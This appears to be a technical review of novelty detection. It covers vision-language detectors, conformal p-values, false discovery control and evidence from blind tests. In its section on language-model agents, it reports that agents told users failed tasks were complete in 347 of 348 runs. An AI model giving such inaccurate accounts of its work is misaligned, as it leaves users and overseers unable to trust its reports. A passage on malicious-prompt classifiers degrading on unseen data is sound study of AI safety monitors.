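Dividing by 0.01 turns small differences in similarity into large differences in weight. In an invented example, the known classes are "dog" and "cat", and the picture shows a fox. Its similarity is 0.22 to "dog" and 0.20 to "cat". With only these two names, "dog" gets 88% of the weight, so the fox is classified as a dog with fairly high confidence. Suppose the developers add "fox", with a similarity of 0.25. Its weight is 20 times that of "dog", and the novelty score is 95%. If they had added "accordion" instead, with a similarity of 0.15, the score would be below 0.1%.

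The list of imagined names therefore matters greatly. A method called NegLabel takes words from a large vocabulary and keeps those least similar to the known classes, as *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) explains. This avoids words that also describe normal images, but it tends to produce "accordion" rather than "fox". Rozumnyi and colleagues instead asked a language model for 20 close relatives of every known class, which gave about 19,600 names. They compared the lists on the same 655 images, again with 5% false alarms:

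| Names added to the known classes | Novelties missed | Precision at a 25% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 60% |
| Dictionary words unlike the known classes | 74.6% | 63% |
| 500 categories suggested by a language model | 70.2% | 67% |
| Close relatives suggested by a language model | 58.6% | 73% |
| True names of the novelties | 13.8% | 85% |

The last two rows use the same models, images and false-alarm rate, so the 45-point difference in misses comes from the names. This difference is an unusually direct measure of how much it helps to know the novelties in advance. The best model, SigLIP2-g, missed 6.0% with the true names and 51.3% with the imagined ones.

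Knowledge of the benchmark may have helped even the imagined names, which were close relatives of the known classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues built both the benchmark and the list of names, and they knew that many of the novelties were close relatives too. On several other datasets, combining close relatives with dictionary words worked better than using either list alone.

Results on other new tests are also mixed. Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection*, built three benchmarks because scores on the usual ones had become too high to separate the methods. One has novelties that are harder to tell from the known classes, and another also tests whether detectors still work when the images' appearance changes. Recent CLIP-based detectors struggled to varying degrees on all three, and none was consistently the best.

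### Novel to the developers, familiar to the model

When given the true names, five of the eight vision-language models missed fewer than 10% of the novelties. They could do this only because they had learned in pretraining what a Denison barb and hundreds of other things look like. The barb is absent from ImageNet's list of classes but already familiar to the models. A good score on such images shows that a model can use what it learned in pretraining, but is little evidence of how it would handle something absent from its pretraining data.

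As the earlier jukebox example showed, a novelty hidden from the developers may still be in a pretrained model's training data. Some evidence suggests that this exposure affects performance. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) reports that a model trained on LAION-400M, a collection of captioned web images, was more likely to classify a test image correctly if it closely resembled an image in that collection. The paper tested classification, not novelty detection, and typical-looking images may be easier to classify for other reasons.

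*Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that CLIP and DINOv2, a network pretrained on unlabeled images, detected novelties far better than networks pretrained only on ImageNet. DINOv2 still did poorly on certain categories, possibly because they were rare in its pretraining data. If so, its advantage is smallest for the things it is least likely to have seen in pretraining.

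Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *ICONIC-444*, warn that familiarity may also inflate the scores of ordinary image classifiers, because one popular set of novelties comes from ImageNet-21k, which developers often use for pretraining. Krumpl and colleagues made a more specialised dataset by photographing objects as they fell through an industrial sorting machine. It has 3.1 million pictures of 444 classes, including varieties of wheat, almonds in different conditions, and broken glass. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* similarly recommends testing on specialised images.

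On these pictures, larger pretrained networks and CLIP had no clear advantage over two small networks trained from scratch, especially for the more difficult novelties. This would be expected if familiarity explained much of the pretrained models' advantage elsewhere. But varieties of wheat are also harder to tell apart than everyday objects, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of familiarity. A cleaner test would be to pretrain the same model twice, once with and once without any pictures of the test novelties.

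The ranking of detectors changed too. With the small networks and a 5% false-alarm rate, GRAM missed 36% of unfamiliar foods, 20% of non-food objects and almost no everyday photographs. SCALE, which led on the ImageNet classifiers, missed 61%, 47% and 53%. Even GRAM missed 91% of wood pellets and 58% of cigarette butts when almonds were the normal data.

A sorting machine with a 5% false alarm rate would also throw away a lot of good food. If one object in a hundred were a non-food item, only about 14% of GRAM's alarms would be correct. With a threshold that allows 1% false alarms, precision would rise to 39%, but GRAM would miss 37% of the non-food objects instead of 20%.

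### Do language-model agents notice unannounced changes?

There is little direct evidence on whether newer and larger pretrained models close the gap. Most tests of language-model agents record whether the agent finishes a task, not whether it notices a change. None of the studies below compares changes the developers knew about with changes hidden from them, so the studies can't show whether an agent's precision drops on unknown novelties.

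The most useful measurements are in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026), because they include false alarms. Six models worked through 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel or managing files. In each trial, a program interfered with one tool result, producing either an explicit error, such as a timeout or a rejected parameter name, or a normal-looking result with a wrong value. Another language model then judged from the tested model's next message whether it had treated the result as a problem.

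Agents reacted to 91.3% of explicit errors but only 58.8% of plausible wrong values. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where nothing was wrong. If a quarter of all results contained a plausible wrong value, only 42% of the agents' alarms would be correct.

Reasoning models noticed 9.3 percentage points fewer faults than ordinary models from the same families, though the difference was clear in only one of the three families. Telling two models to check every result made no measurable difference. None of the six models was among the strongest of late 2026, so these rates may be out of date. Each fault also lasted for only one call, which makes it more like a glitch than a lasting change in the agent's world.

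*Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studied lasting changes. In one test, an agent uses a calendar tool to schedule a meeting, and the tool lists participants in a field called "attendees". The calendar service then renames the field "guests" without notice. If the agent uses the old name for the next meeting, the service accepts the request but saves the meeting without participants.

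Agents with no earlier experience of the tool often searched its documentation before making a change. They did so in every run when only the documentation listed the fields, and in 70% of runs when the meaning of a number had changed. Agents with experience searched in at most 6% of runs, whether their experience was still valid or out of date. They also referred to the earlier task equally often in both cases, so neither behaviour in these agents is a useful sign of novelty.

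When the tool's definition listed the current fields or values, agents with outdated experience completed 49% of tasks correctly. On the rest, they mostly repeated their old request. In 347 of the 348 failed runs across the tests with complete documentation, the agents told the user that the task was done.

In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) changed the computer systems in which agents worked, for example by making a folder read-only. A language model labelled each step of the agents' work. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised the change about equally often, in 80.6% and 80.0% of runs, but GPT-5.5 went on to identify the cause in 78.5% of runs and Grok-4.20 in only 55.3%. Agents therefore need to identify the cause of a change as well as notice it.

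The 80% can't be compared directly with Kraishan's results. Singh and colleagues' labels cover only runs with a change, so there is no false-alarm rate. A read-only folder produces an error message, which is much easier to notice than a wrong value. GPT-5.5 also designed the changes and labelled the runs, and the team kept a changed task only if GPT-5.5 had solved it at least once. All of this may favour GPT-5.5.

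An agent's behaviour can be an indirect sign that it has noticed a change. Across the 20 models in *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026), the average number of rounds of tool use per task rose from 10.7 to 12.7 when the environment changed. Extra rounds may mean that an agent is investigating, or only that the task has become harder. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) points out that an agent also has to distinguish a temporary failure from a permanent change. An agent that treats every timeout as a new rule would have poor precision even if it detected every real rule change.

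### Prompts from an unseen dataset

Detectors that check a language model's inputs also do worse on sources they have not seen. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained linear classifiers on a language model's internal activations to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones. The classifiers used about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. A malicious prompt isn't necessarily novel, but a dataset the classifier has never seen raises the same problem as an unknown novelty.

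With Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 99.6% when the test and training prompts came from the same datasets. It fell to 91.2% when Fomin held out each dataset in turn. The drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points across four models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and partial results for a 70-billion-parameter model fit the same pattern.

Many of the datasets contained only malicious prompts or only harmless ones, so the classifiers could get the right answer just by recognising the dataset. Another classifier could identify the dataset with 96.6% accuracy. This shortcut doesn't explain the whole gap, since 12.5 points remained on five datasets that contained both kinds of prompt.

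Unlike Lee and Kang, who kept the normal images the same, Fomin also held out datasets of harmless prompts. The drop may therefore come partly from unfamiliar harmless prompts that look suspicious and partly from malicious ones that look harmless. Combining scores from separately trained classifiers may also lower the AUROC a little, because the scores can be on different scales. Measuring the loss of precision would require fixing a threshold beforehand and counting the false alarms on each unseen set of harmless prompts.

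## Can false alarms be limited before the novelties are known?

Developers who have seen no novelties can still limit how often a detector flags normal cases, provided that later normal cases resemble earlier ones. They can also limit the average share of alarms that are false. Neither limit guarantees that the detector will catch any novelties.

### Setting a threshold on normal data

The false-positive rate F is calculated only from normal cases, so novelties don't affect it. To keep F near 5%, developers can score normal cases held back from training and choose a threshold that 5% of the scores exceed. Goel and colleagues also used held-back normal data to set the threshold of their actor model.

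This method can't guarantee a particular precision, because precision also depends on the base rate of novelties and the true-positive rate. If the false-positive rate F is 1% and one case in a hundred is novel, precision is 45% when the detector catches 80% of the novelties and 9% when it catches 10%.

### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value shows how unusual a score is among normal scores. It takes four steps:

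1. Train the detector on normal data.
2. Score n other normal cases, called calibration cases.
3. Score the new case and count the calibration cases that score at least as high.
4. Calculate p = (1 + that count) / (n + 1).

Suppose developers calibrate an autoencoder on 999 normal pictures, and four of those pictures score at least as high as a new picture. The new picture's p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005, where each added 1 counts the new picture itself.

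If the new picture is normal, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 0.5% chance of a p-value of 0.005 or less. Raising an alarm whenever p is at most 0.05 therefore gives an average false-positive rate of at most 5%. This works for any detector and any distribution of scores.

The argument requires the calibration cases and new normal cases to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probabilities. Training pictures can't serve as calibration cases because the networks may reconstruct them unusually well, which would make new normal pictures look novel by comparison.

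### Choosing alarms from a batch

Suppose a batch has 95 normal cases and five novel ones. Flagging every case with a p-value of at most 10% would produce about 9.5 false alarms, so precision would be about 34% even if the detector caught all five novelties.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995, chooses a threshold based on the p-values in the batch. Given m cases and a limit α on the expected share of flagged cases that are false alarms, it sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most αk/m. It then flags the k cases with the smallest p-values.

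With 100 cases and a 10% limit, the kth p-value must be at most 0.001k. These p-values are invented:

| k | kth smallest p-value | Limit | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.002 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.003 | No |
| 4 | 0.004 | 0.004 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.005 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.009 | 0.006 | No |

If all the later p-values also exceed their limits, the procedure flags the first five cases. It includes the third case because the fifth case's p-value is within its limit.

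A hundred normal cases would produce an average of 0.5 p-values at or below 0.005. The batch has five, so an estimated 0.5/5, or 10%, of them are false alarms. If it had only two, the estimate would have been 25%, and the procedure would have needed a stricter threshold. The procedure uses the number of low p-values in the batch instead of the base rate and true-positive rate, which are unknown.

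Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, proved that this keeps the expected false share, known as the false discovery rate, at or below α times the share of normal cases. With 95 normal cases in the batch, the limit is 9.5%. The limit holds whatever the novelties look like, even if they depend on one another.

The proof had to account for all the p-values sharing one calibration set. If that set's scores happen to be low, every new case looks more unusual. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still works under this kind of dependence, but some other methods do not. Fisher's combination test, which pools p-values to check whether a batch contains any outliers, should give a false alarm 5% of the time at its usual setting. Bates and colleagues calculate that the rate is 20.5% when there are three times as many test cases as calibration cases.

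### Too few calibration cases for a lone alarm

The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). With 999 calibration cases, it is 0.001, which equals the limit for k = 1 in the example, so the detector can flag a single case. With 99, it is 0.01, which is within the limit only when k is at least 10. If a jukebox were the only novelty, the detector would then not flag it, however strange it looked, unless enough normal cases also had very low p-values.

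Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Beyond Validity*, give the smallest number of alarms that the procedure can raise as

m / (α(n + 1)), rounded up

With 1,000 calibration cases, 1,000 test cases and a 10% limit, the minimum is 10 alarms. In tests under these conditions, a perfect detector, which scored every novelty above every normal case, caught all the novelties when there were 10, but an average of only 3.1% when there were five. A few more calibration cases don't help, because the minimum stays above five until there are 1,999.

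Whether a novelty raises an alarm can also depend on the other cases in the batch. In another of their simulations, a detector with an AUROC of 99% flagged a novel case 74.5% of the time in a batch of 25, but 44.7% of the time in a batch of 250. The case was the only novelty in each batch and had the same p-value in both. Replacing nine of the normal cases in the larger batch with novel ones raised the rate at which it was flagged to 69.9%.

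Developers with little normal data can use methods that don't need a separate calibration set. Lee, Popov and Ren (2025), in *Full conformal novelty detection*, describe one that also limits the false discovery rate. They report that it can detect many novelties even with limited reference data, and apply it to malicious prompts for language models.

### A 10% limit does not mean 90% precision

The limit applies to an average over many batches and calibration sets. In the example with five alarms, the actual false share must be a multiple of 20%, so it can't be exactly 10%. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, a 2026 paper, addresses the actual false share rather than the average.

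A batch without alarms counts as having a false share of zero, which matters a lot when novelties are rare. In a batch of normal cases, every alarm is false, so the procedure keeps the average false share at 10% by raising no alarms in about nine out of ten such batches.

Suppose ten of 100 batches each contain one obvious novelty and the other 90 contain none. The detector raises ten correct alarms. About nine of the normal batches also produce a false alarm, and the ten batches with a novelty add roughly two more. More than half of all alarms are false, although the expected share of false alarms in each batch is within the 10% limit. Precision over a detector's lifetime can therefore be much lower than the limit suggests.

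The false-positive rate also varies with which cases happen to be chosen for calibration. Bates and colleagues note that it follows a beta distribution across calibration sets. With 999 calibration cases and a threshold of p = 0.10, the rate is between about 8% and 12% for 95% of calibration sets. At stricter thresholds, it varies more relative to the intended rate. At p = 0.001, about 14% of calibration sets give more than twice the intended rate.

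Developers can protect themselves by adjusting the p-values upwards, so that the limit holds for at least a chosen share of calibration sets. This can cost a lot of detections. Hennhöfer and Preisach simulated novel scores that averaged three standard deviations above normal ones, and found that the ordinary procedure exceeded its 10% limit for 31% of calibration sets of 1,000 cases. The adjustment reduced this to at most 2%, but the share of novelties caught fell sharply:

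| Calibration cases | No adjustment | Limit holds for 80% of sets | Limit holds for 90% | Limit holds for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 55.7% | 5.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 5,000 | 60.8% | 51.5% | 48.1% | 42.4% |

### The guarantee allows any number of misses

A detector that never raises an alarm has no false alarms and satisfies every limit described so far. Bates and colleagues applied one type of detector to seven public datasets, with one outlier in every ten test cases and a 20% limit on the expected false share. These are five of the results:

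| Dataset | Average false share | Outliers caught |
|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 19.6% | 98.1% |
| Credit card fraud | 19.1% | 67.9% |
| Mammography | 18.7% | 17.6% |
| Cover | 9.9% | 1.2% |
| ALOI | 2.5% | 0.0% |

The average false share was within the limit on all five, but the share of outliers caught ranged from almost all to none. Conformal p-values keep the detector's ranking of cases, so they can't help when the score doesn't separate novel cases from normal ones.

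A good AUROC doesn't guarantee that a detector will catch many novelties either. Hennhöfer and Preisach compared two simulated detectors, each with an AUROC of 90%, on batches where 5% of cases were novel. One caught 49.5% of the novelties and the other caught 0.02%, because only the first gave many novelties scores that normal cases almost never reach.

### Episodes made of dependent steps

Successive camera images are not independent, so developers can't treat each one as a separate calibration case. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, avoid this problem by giving each robot run a single score. Their monitor predicts what the robot's cameras will record next and measures how uncertain the prediction is. They smooth this uncertainty over time, take its maximum as the run's score, and compare that score with those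 of held-back normal runs.

Steps within a run can then depend on one another, as long as the runs are exchangeable. The limit covers false alarms at any point in the run, so it doesn't grow with each step. Ward and colleagues warn that worn hardware, drifting sensors or a change in how people operate the robot can invalidate the limit.

If the limit is not very strict, a few calibration runs are enough. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 successful runs and a 5% limit, so the threshold is the highest score in any of the 19. A new successful run has a one-in-20 chance of exceeding it. But with so few runs, about 14% of calibration sets would give a false-positive rate above 10%.

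The same method could limit early false alarms in Polycraft, where the chance of one grows over as many as 20 normal episodes. Developers could set the threshold at the highest score from 19 normal runs of 20 episodes each, or 380 episodes in all. At most 5% of trials should then have an early false alarm, if the test worlds resemble the calibration worlds.

Open-world agents may often violate that condition, because an unfamiliar task can still be ordinary. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), on monitoring robots for failures, acknowledges that unseen tasks are unavailable for calibration. Its scores for successful runs were similar on seen and unseen tasks, which is encouraging but doesn't extend the guarantee to other tasks.

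### Alarms raised one at a time

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs a complete batch of cases, but an agent may have to respond to each one immediately. *e-GAI* (2025) limits the expected share of alarms that are false when decisions are made in sequence, even if the cases depend on one another in complicated ways. It assumes that the evidence for each new case is valid given everything that came before.

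Other methods test whether the whole stream has changed. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, use a calculation that works like gambling. A gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on where each new score will rank among n fixed calibration scores. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, so expected wealth stays at 1 and the chance that wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. A detector that raises its alarm at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however long it runs.

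To make the bets fair, the method has to account for comparing every score with the same calibration set. The n calibration scores create n + 1 possible places. If N of the earlier new scores landed in a particular place, the chance that the tth new score lands there is

(1 + N) / (n + t)

With 999 calibration scores, the first new score has a 1/1,000 chance of exceeding them all. If it does, the second new score's chance of exceeding them all rises to 2/1,001, because the first result suggests that the highest calibration score was not especially high.

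This method suits lasting changes, since it needs several cases to build wealth. With its simplest bet and a 5% limit, a novelty present from the start that always scored above all 999 calibration cases would raise the alarm at the ninth case. That bet detects scores that are generally higher or lower, so it can miss a change that spreads them in both directions. Kuang and Xia add a second bet for such changes and average the two.

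These methods assume that normal cases are independent and that their distribution never changes. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) uses a similar method with a fixed set of 500 scores from harmless inputs. It reports its low false-alarm rate as a measurement on the streams tested, not a proven limit, and notes that harmless drift would violate the assumptions.

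A detector that adds new cases to its calibration set to keep up with drift can come to treat a novelty as typical before raising an alarm. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) explains that cases from after a change enter the comparison set and make later ones look typical.

Novel cases can also get into the original calibration set by mistake. Suppose five of the 999 calibration pictures contain an unnoticed jukebox and have very high scores. A new novelty that scores just below them has a p-value of at least 0.006, which is too high for it to be the only alarm in a batch of 100. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) finds that contamination usually reduces detections in this way. If the unnoticed novel cases have unusually low scores, contamination can increase false alarms instead.

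### When normal data change

All these limits depend on how normal cases score after calibration. The visual detector in Polycraft flagged a larger share of normal episodes in the second round of its test than in the first. If that increase was not due to chance, a threshold set on earlier normal data would also have produced more false alarms in the second round.

A small shift in the scores for normal cases can greatly increase false alarms at strict thresholds. Suppose these scores follow a bell curve and later rise by half a standard deviation. A threshold set for 10% false alarms then gives 22%, about twice as many. A threshold set for 0.1% gives 0.48%, almost five times as many. In a batch of 100 normal cases, the chance of at least one false alarm at the stricter threshold rises from about 10% to 38%.

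Developers can correct for some changes by giving more weight to the calibration cases that resemble current conditions. Suppose 900 of 1,000 calibration pictures were taken by day and 100 at night, and the detector flags 3% of normal day pictures and 23% of normal night pictures. Its overall false-positive rate is 5%. If half of later pictures are taken at night, the rate rises to 13%.

The correct weight for a picture is how common its type is now divided by how common it was in calibration. This is 0.5/0.1 = 5 for night pictures and 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for day pictures. The weighted p-value is

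p = (weight of the new case + weight of calibration cases scoring at least as high) / (weight of the new case + weight of all calibration cases)

The total calibration weight is 1,000, so the smallest p-value a night picture can get is 5/1,005, or about 0.005. Without weights it would be about 0.001. With a 10% limit, the detector can flag a night picture only if it raises at least five alarms in the batch of 100. Weighting corrects the false-positive rate, but the 100 night pictures are still too few to support a lone alarm.

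Weighting also can't correct for conditions that were absent from the calibration data. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) states that every kind of normal case that occurs in use must have had some chance of appearing in that data. If all the calibration pictures come from summer, reweighting them can't show how the detector will score normal pictures of snow.

Developers usually have to estimate the weights, which introduces another source of error. Hennhöfer and Preisach cite a bound for a weighted selection method whose weights are estimated from separate data. Under that bound, if every estimated weight is within a factor of 1.5 of the correct one, a 10% limit on the expected false share can rise to about 22%. Estimating weights from recent unlabelled cases is also risky, because any novelties among them would be counted as part of the new normal conditions.

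Even with correct weights, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can exceed its limit on the expected share of alarms that are false. In *Almost Controlled*, Lim (2026) constructs an example with 80 calibration cases, eight test cases and a 10% limit in which that share is 11.4%. The largest weight is an extreme 137 times the smallest, and no violation had appeared in earlier experiments. Lim also calculates a stricter setting that keeps the share within the limit when the weights are known.

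### Adapting without absorbing the novelty

*Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for signals that change continually, such as readings from industrial equipment. The method compares each forecasting error with past errors and learns how much weight to give each past error. It can learn, for example, that errors follow a daily cycle.

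The limit on the false-alarm rate is α plus a penalty. The penalty is a weighted average of how much the probabilities would change if the new error swapped places with each past one. If every swap changed them by 0.03, an α of 5% would give a limit of nearly 8%. Developers seldom know how large these changes are, so the formula is more useful for showing which past errors deserve weight than for guaranteeing a particular rate. The method works best when past data are mostly normal.

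*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor meant to separate changes that a system can adapt to from those that need an alarm. In the paper's example, a model predicts a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If a hospital starts to treat more young adults, who are well represented in the original data, the monitor adjusts its weights and raises no alarm. It raises an alarm if patients are much older than any in the original data, or if a new microbe makes children unusually ill.

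The monitor needs data on which patients developed sepsis to recognise the new microbe, because its score measures the error in the model's prediction. The false-alarm limit also depends on the weights correctly describing the mild change. Prinster and colleagues have since corrected their theory by adding a missing assumption.

With enough feedback, developers can drop most assumptions about how the data change. In *Online selective conformal inference*, Humbert, Gazin and colleagues (2025) adjust the threshold after each alarm according to whether it was correct. They prove that, for any sequence of cases, the actual share of false alarms among all alarms so far cannot exceed a limit that approaches the chosen level as alarms accumulate. In one illustration, cars and trucks were normal and cats were novel. The method raised eight alarms in 20 pictures, one of them false, while three earlier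 methods raised no alarms.

The method requires someone to reveal the right answer after each decision. A bank that investigates every flagged payment can supply much of this feedback, but an agent in a SAIL-ON trial can't use the method if nobody tells it whether its alarms are correct.

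## What must a test with hidden novelties show to support a claim of robustness?

Developers can limit false alarms using only normal data, but they need to test a detector on novelties to show that it will catch new ones. The strength of that evidence depends much more on how many kinds of novelty the test includes than on how many episodes. A detector that catches nine hidden kinds out of nine could still miss up to 28% of similar kinds. If it catches 59 out of 59, it could still miss up to 5%.

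### How many kinds are enough?

Suppose a detector misses a share q of the kinds of novelty in some large collection, and testers draw n kinds from it at random. The detector catches all n with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound, the largest q that a perfect score leaves plausible:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Kinds tested, all caught | Share of kinds the detector could still miss |
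|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 9 | 28% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If the detector misses one kind, testers need 93 kinds instead of 59 to keep the bound at 5%.

Only kinds of novelty within the scope of the claim count towards n. Thai and colleagues' Monopoly agent faced more than 60 hidden novelties and scored perfectly in eight of nine combinations of category and difficulty. If the novelties were split evenly, each combination had about seven, and a perfect score on seven gives a bound of 35% for that combination.

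A test also gives weaker evidence of robustness when its novelties closely resemble one another. *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds* (Kejriwal, Thomas and Li, 2026) tested fixed strategies, rather than detectors, on 20 novelties in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players choose in each round whether to cooperate. All 20 novelties changed the same four payoffs. A detector that checked only those four numbers could catch every one of them and still miss a change in the number of rounds.

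The formula also assumes that testers can draw kinds at random, which requires a list to draw from. *AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024) describes a classifier that learnt 54 kinds of freshwater insect to monitor stream health. The United States has about 1,200 species. If testers drew 59 unfamiliar ones at random and the detector flagged them all, the 5% bound would apply to American species, but not to the other 75,000 or so species worldwide or to the leaves and rubbish in field samples.

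Open-world agents have no such list. *NovelGym* (2024), a set of tools for testing them, describes the space of possible novelties as unbounded. Testers can sample only novelties that somebody has thought of, so the bound applies at best to other novelties that the same people might have written.

### What repeated episodes add

Running one novelty many times is cheap, but the repeats mostly give information about that novelty. Statisticians account for this with the design effect:

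design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of episodes per novelty, and ρ is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between novelties. If ρ is 1, every episode with a given novelty has the same result. Dividing the total number of episodes by the design effect gives the number of independent episodes that would be equally informative.

In the unknown round of Goel and colleagues' vision test, nine novelties shared about 1,000 episodes, or 111 each. Without a detection rate for each novelty, ρ is unknown. A value of 0.3 would mean that the rates for individual novelties typically differed from the average by about 20 percentage points. The table shows what the episodes would then be worth, along with two alternative designs:

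| ρ | 9 novelties, 111 episodes each | 9 novelties, 1,110 episodes each | 111 novelties, 9 episodes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 83 | 89 | 555 |
| 0.3 | 29 | 30 | 294 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 18 | 200 |

If ρ is 0.3, the true-positive rate of 84.9% would have a margin of error of about 13 points, compared with 2 points if all 1,000 episodes were independent. Running ten times as many episodes would add only as much information as one more independent episode.

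In *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, Langley (2019) advises researchers to average results over tens of trials. Averaging reduces the effect of chance within a trial, but not the effect of which novelties the testers happened to choose.

Testers have a practical reason to repeat the same types of novelty, because new types can take a long time to prepare. *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*, by Lippmann, Fried and colleagues, reports that preparing one type of attack for a computer security test took between a week and a month. At that rate, one person would need between one and five years to prepare 59 types.

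### How hidden is a hidden novelty?

Testers can vary how much they hide from developers. In the mildest case, they hide a new instance of a category that developers have practised on, such as another unfamiliar block in Polycraft. They can also hide a whole category, so that developers have no examples of it. The most demanding test uses a change outside every category the developers know about.

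Dietterich distinguishes between what a system can represent, what its designers know about, and everything else that could happen. A new instance of a familiar category usually lies within what the designers know about, even if they don't know its details. The testers' knowledge is limited too, so they can surprise developers only with things that they have thought of and the developers haven't. This becomes harder once both groups have agreed on a list of categories.

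SAIL-ON's 2019 presentation to prospective participants listed nine varieties of novelty, including new object classes, relations, capabilities and goals. Langley matched each variety to a part of his own scheme for describing environments, and noted that a simulator able to vary those parts could produce all nine. Developers could have made practice novelties in the same way. A SAIL-ON working group also produced a hierarchy of novelties, which Gamage and colleagues used to design their Angry Birds test. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) reproduces the hierarchy.

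The hidden novelties in Goel and colleagues' full Polycraft test were new instances, since they came from categories that the developers had practised on.

In *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning*, Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues distinguish weak, semi-strong and strong forms of open-world learning. They argue that a fully developed system should be antifragile, meaning that it gets better at handling adverse events, as an immune system does, rather than merely withstanding them. A concealed test drawn from agreed categories can support a claim of robustness within those categories, but not a claim of antifragility. Testing for antifragility would require a series of different novelties, to see whether the agent handles the tenth better than the first. A SAIL-ON trial contains only one novelty, so even a perfect score is not evidence of antifragility.

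Xu (2024) argues in *What Do You Mean by "Open World"?* that only a fully open world can test intelligence, because a partially open one encourages developers to build skills for particular problems. Xu accepts that partially open worlds are useful for research if people examine the assumptions built into the systems they test. For a novelty detector, the most important assumption is what its developers expected to change.

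### Old and new attacks on computer networks

MIT Lincoln Laboratory ran two blind tests of intrusion detectors for DARPA, in 1998 and 1999. It simulated the network traffic of a small Air Force base and launched attacks on the base's computers. In 1998, participants tuned their systems on seven weeks of labelled traffic, then ran them on two weeks of unlabelled traffic that included new attacks.

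At 10 false alarms a day, the two best systems in each of four attack categories caught an average of 63% to 93% of old attacks. They caught fewer than 25% of new attempts to disrupt a service and of new attempts by outsiders to gain access. But they did about as well on new network scans, and on new attempts by ordinary users to take full control, as on old ones. Lippmann and colleagues explain that the new attacks in these last two categories resembled the old ones more closely.

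The top three systems all missed the four attacks that the laboratory had invented for the test, but only five of the other 11 new attacks. This is weak evidence that the invented attacks were harder to detect, because all four would be among the nine misses about one time in 11 even if they were no harder than the rest. A small change to an old attack could also defeat a detector. Most systems missed a version of an attack called warez that downloaded smaller files than the version in the training data.

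The laboratory wrote many more new attacks for 1999 and disguised some old ones. Lippmann, Haines and colleagues report in *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* that the best system for each category caught an average of 72% of undisguised old attacks and 19% of new ones, again at 10 false alarms a day. For ten of the 58 attack types, no system detected any of the 33 instances. Four of the ten were new, four were disguised versions of earlier attacks, and two were old. Because results were so similar within each type, more instances of the same ten would have added very little information.

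Even these figures may overstate how well the detectors work. The laboratory counted only attacks that a system's developers had said it was designed to detect, and it used the test results to choose the best detection rate within the limit on false alarms.

### Known and unknown fake voices

ASVspoof is a series of public challenges for software that detects artificial speech. The first, in 2015, used ten algorithms for generating fake voices. Developers had samples from five, and the other five appeared only in the test. *Introduction to Voice Presentation Attack Detection and Recent Advances* (Sahidullah, Delgado and colleagues, 2019) gives the equal error rates of the top five systems. A system's equal error rate is its error rate at the threshold where it accepts the same share of fake recordings as it rejects of genuine ones.

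| System | Known algorithms | Unknown algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.408% | 2.013% |
| B | 0.008% | 3.922% |
| C | 0.058% | 4.998% |
| D | 0.003% | 5.231% |
| E | 0.041% | 5.347% |

Choosing among the five systems by their results on fakes from known algorithms would have been a mistake. It would have selected System D, which was second worst on unknown algorithms, and ranked System A last, although System A was the best on unknown algorithms.

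Held-out development data did not reveal how much worse the three detectors in *Using Deep Learning for Detecting Spoofing Attacks on Speech Signals* (2015) would do on unknown spoofing algorithms. Their error on that data was close to their error on known algorithms in the test, but they made clearly more errors on unknown ones.

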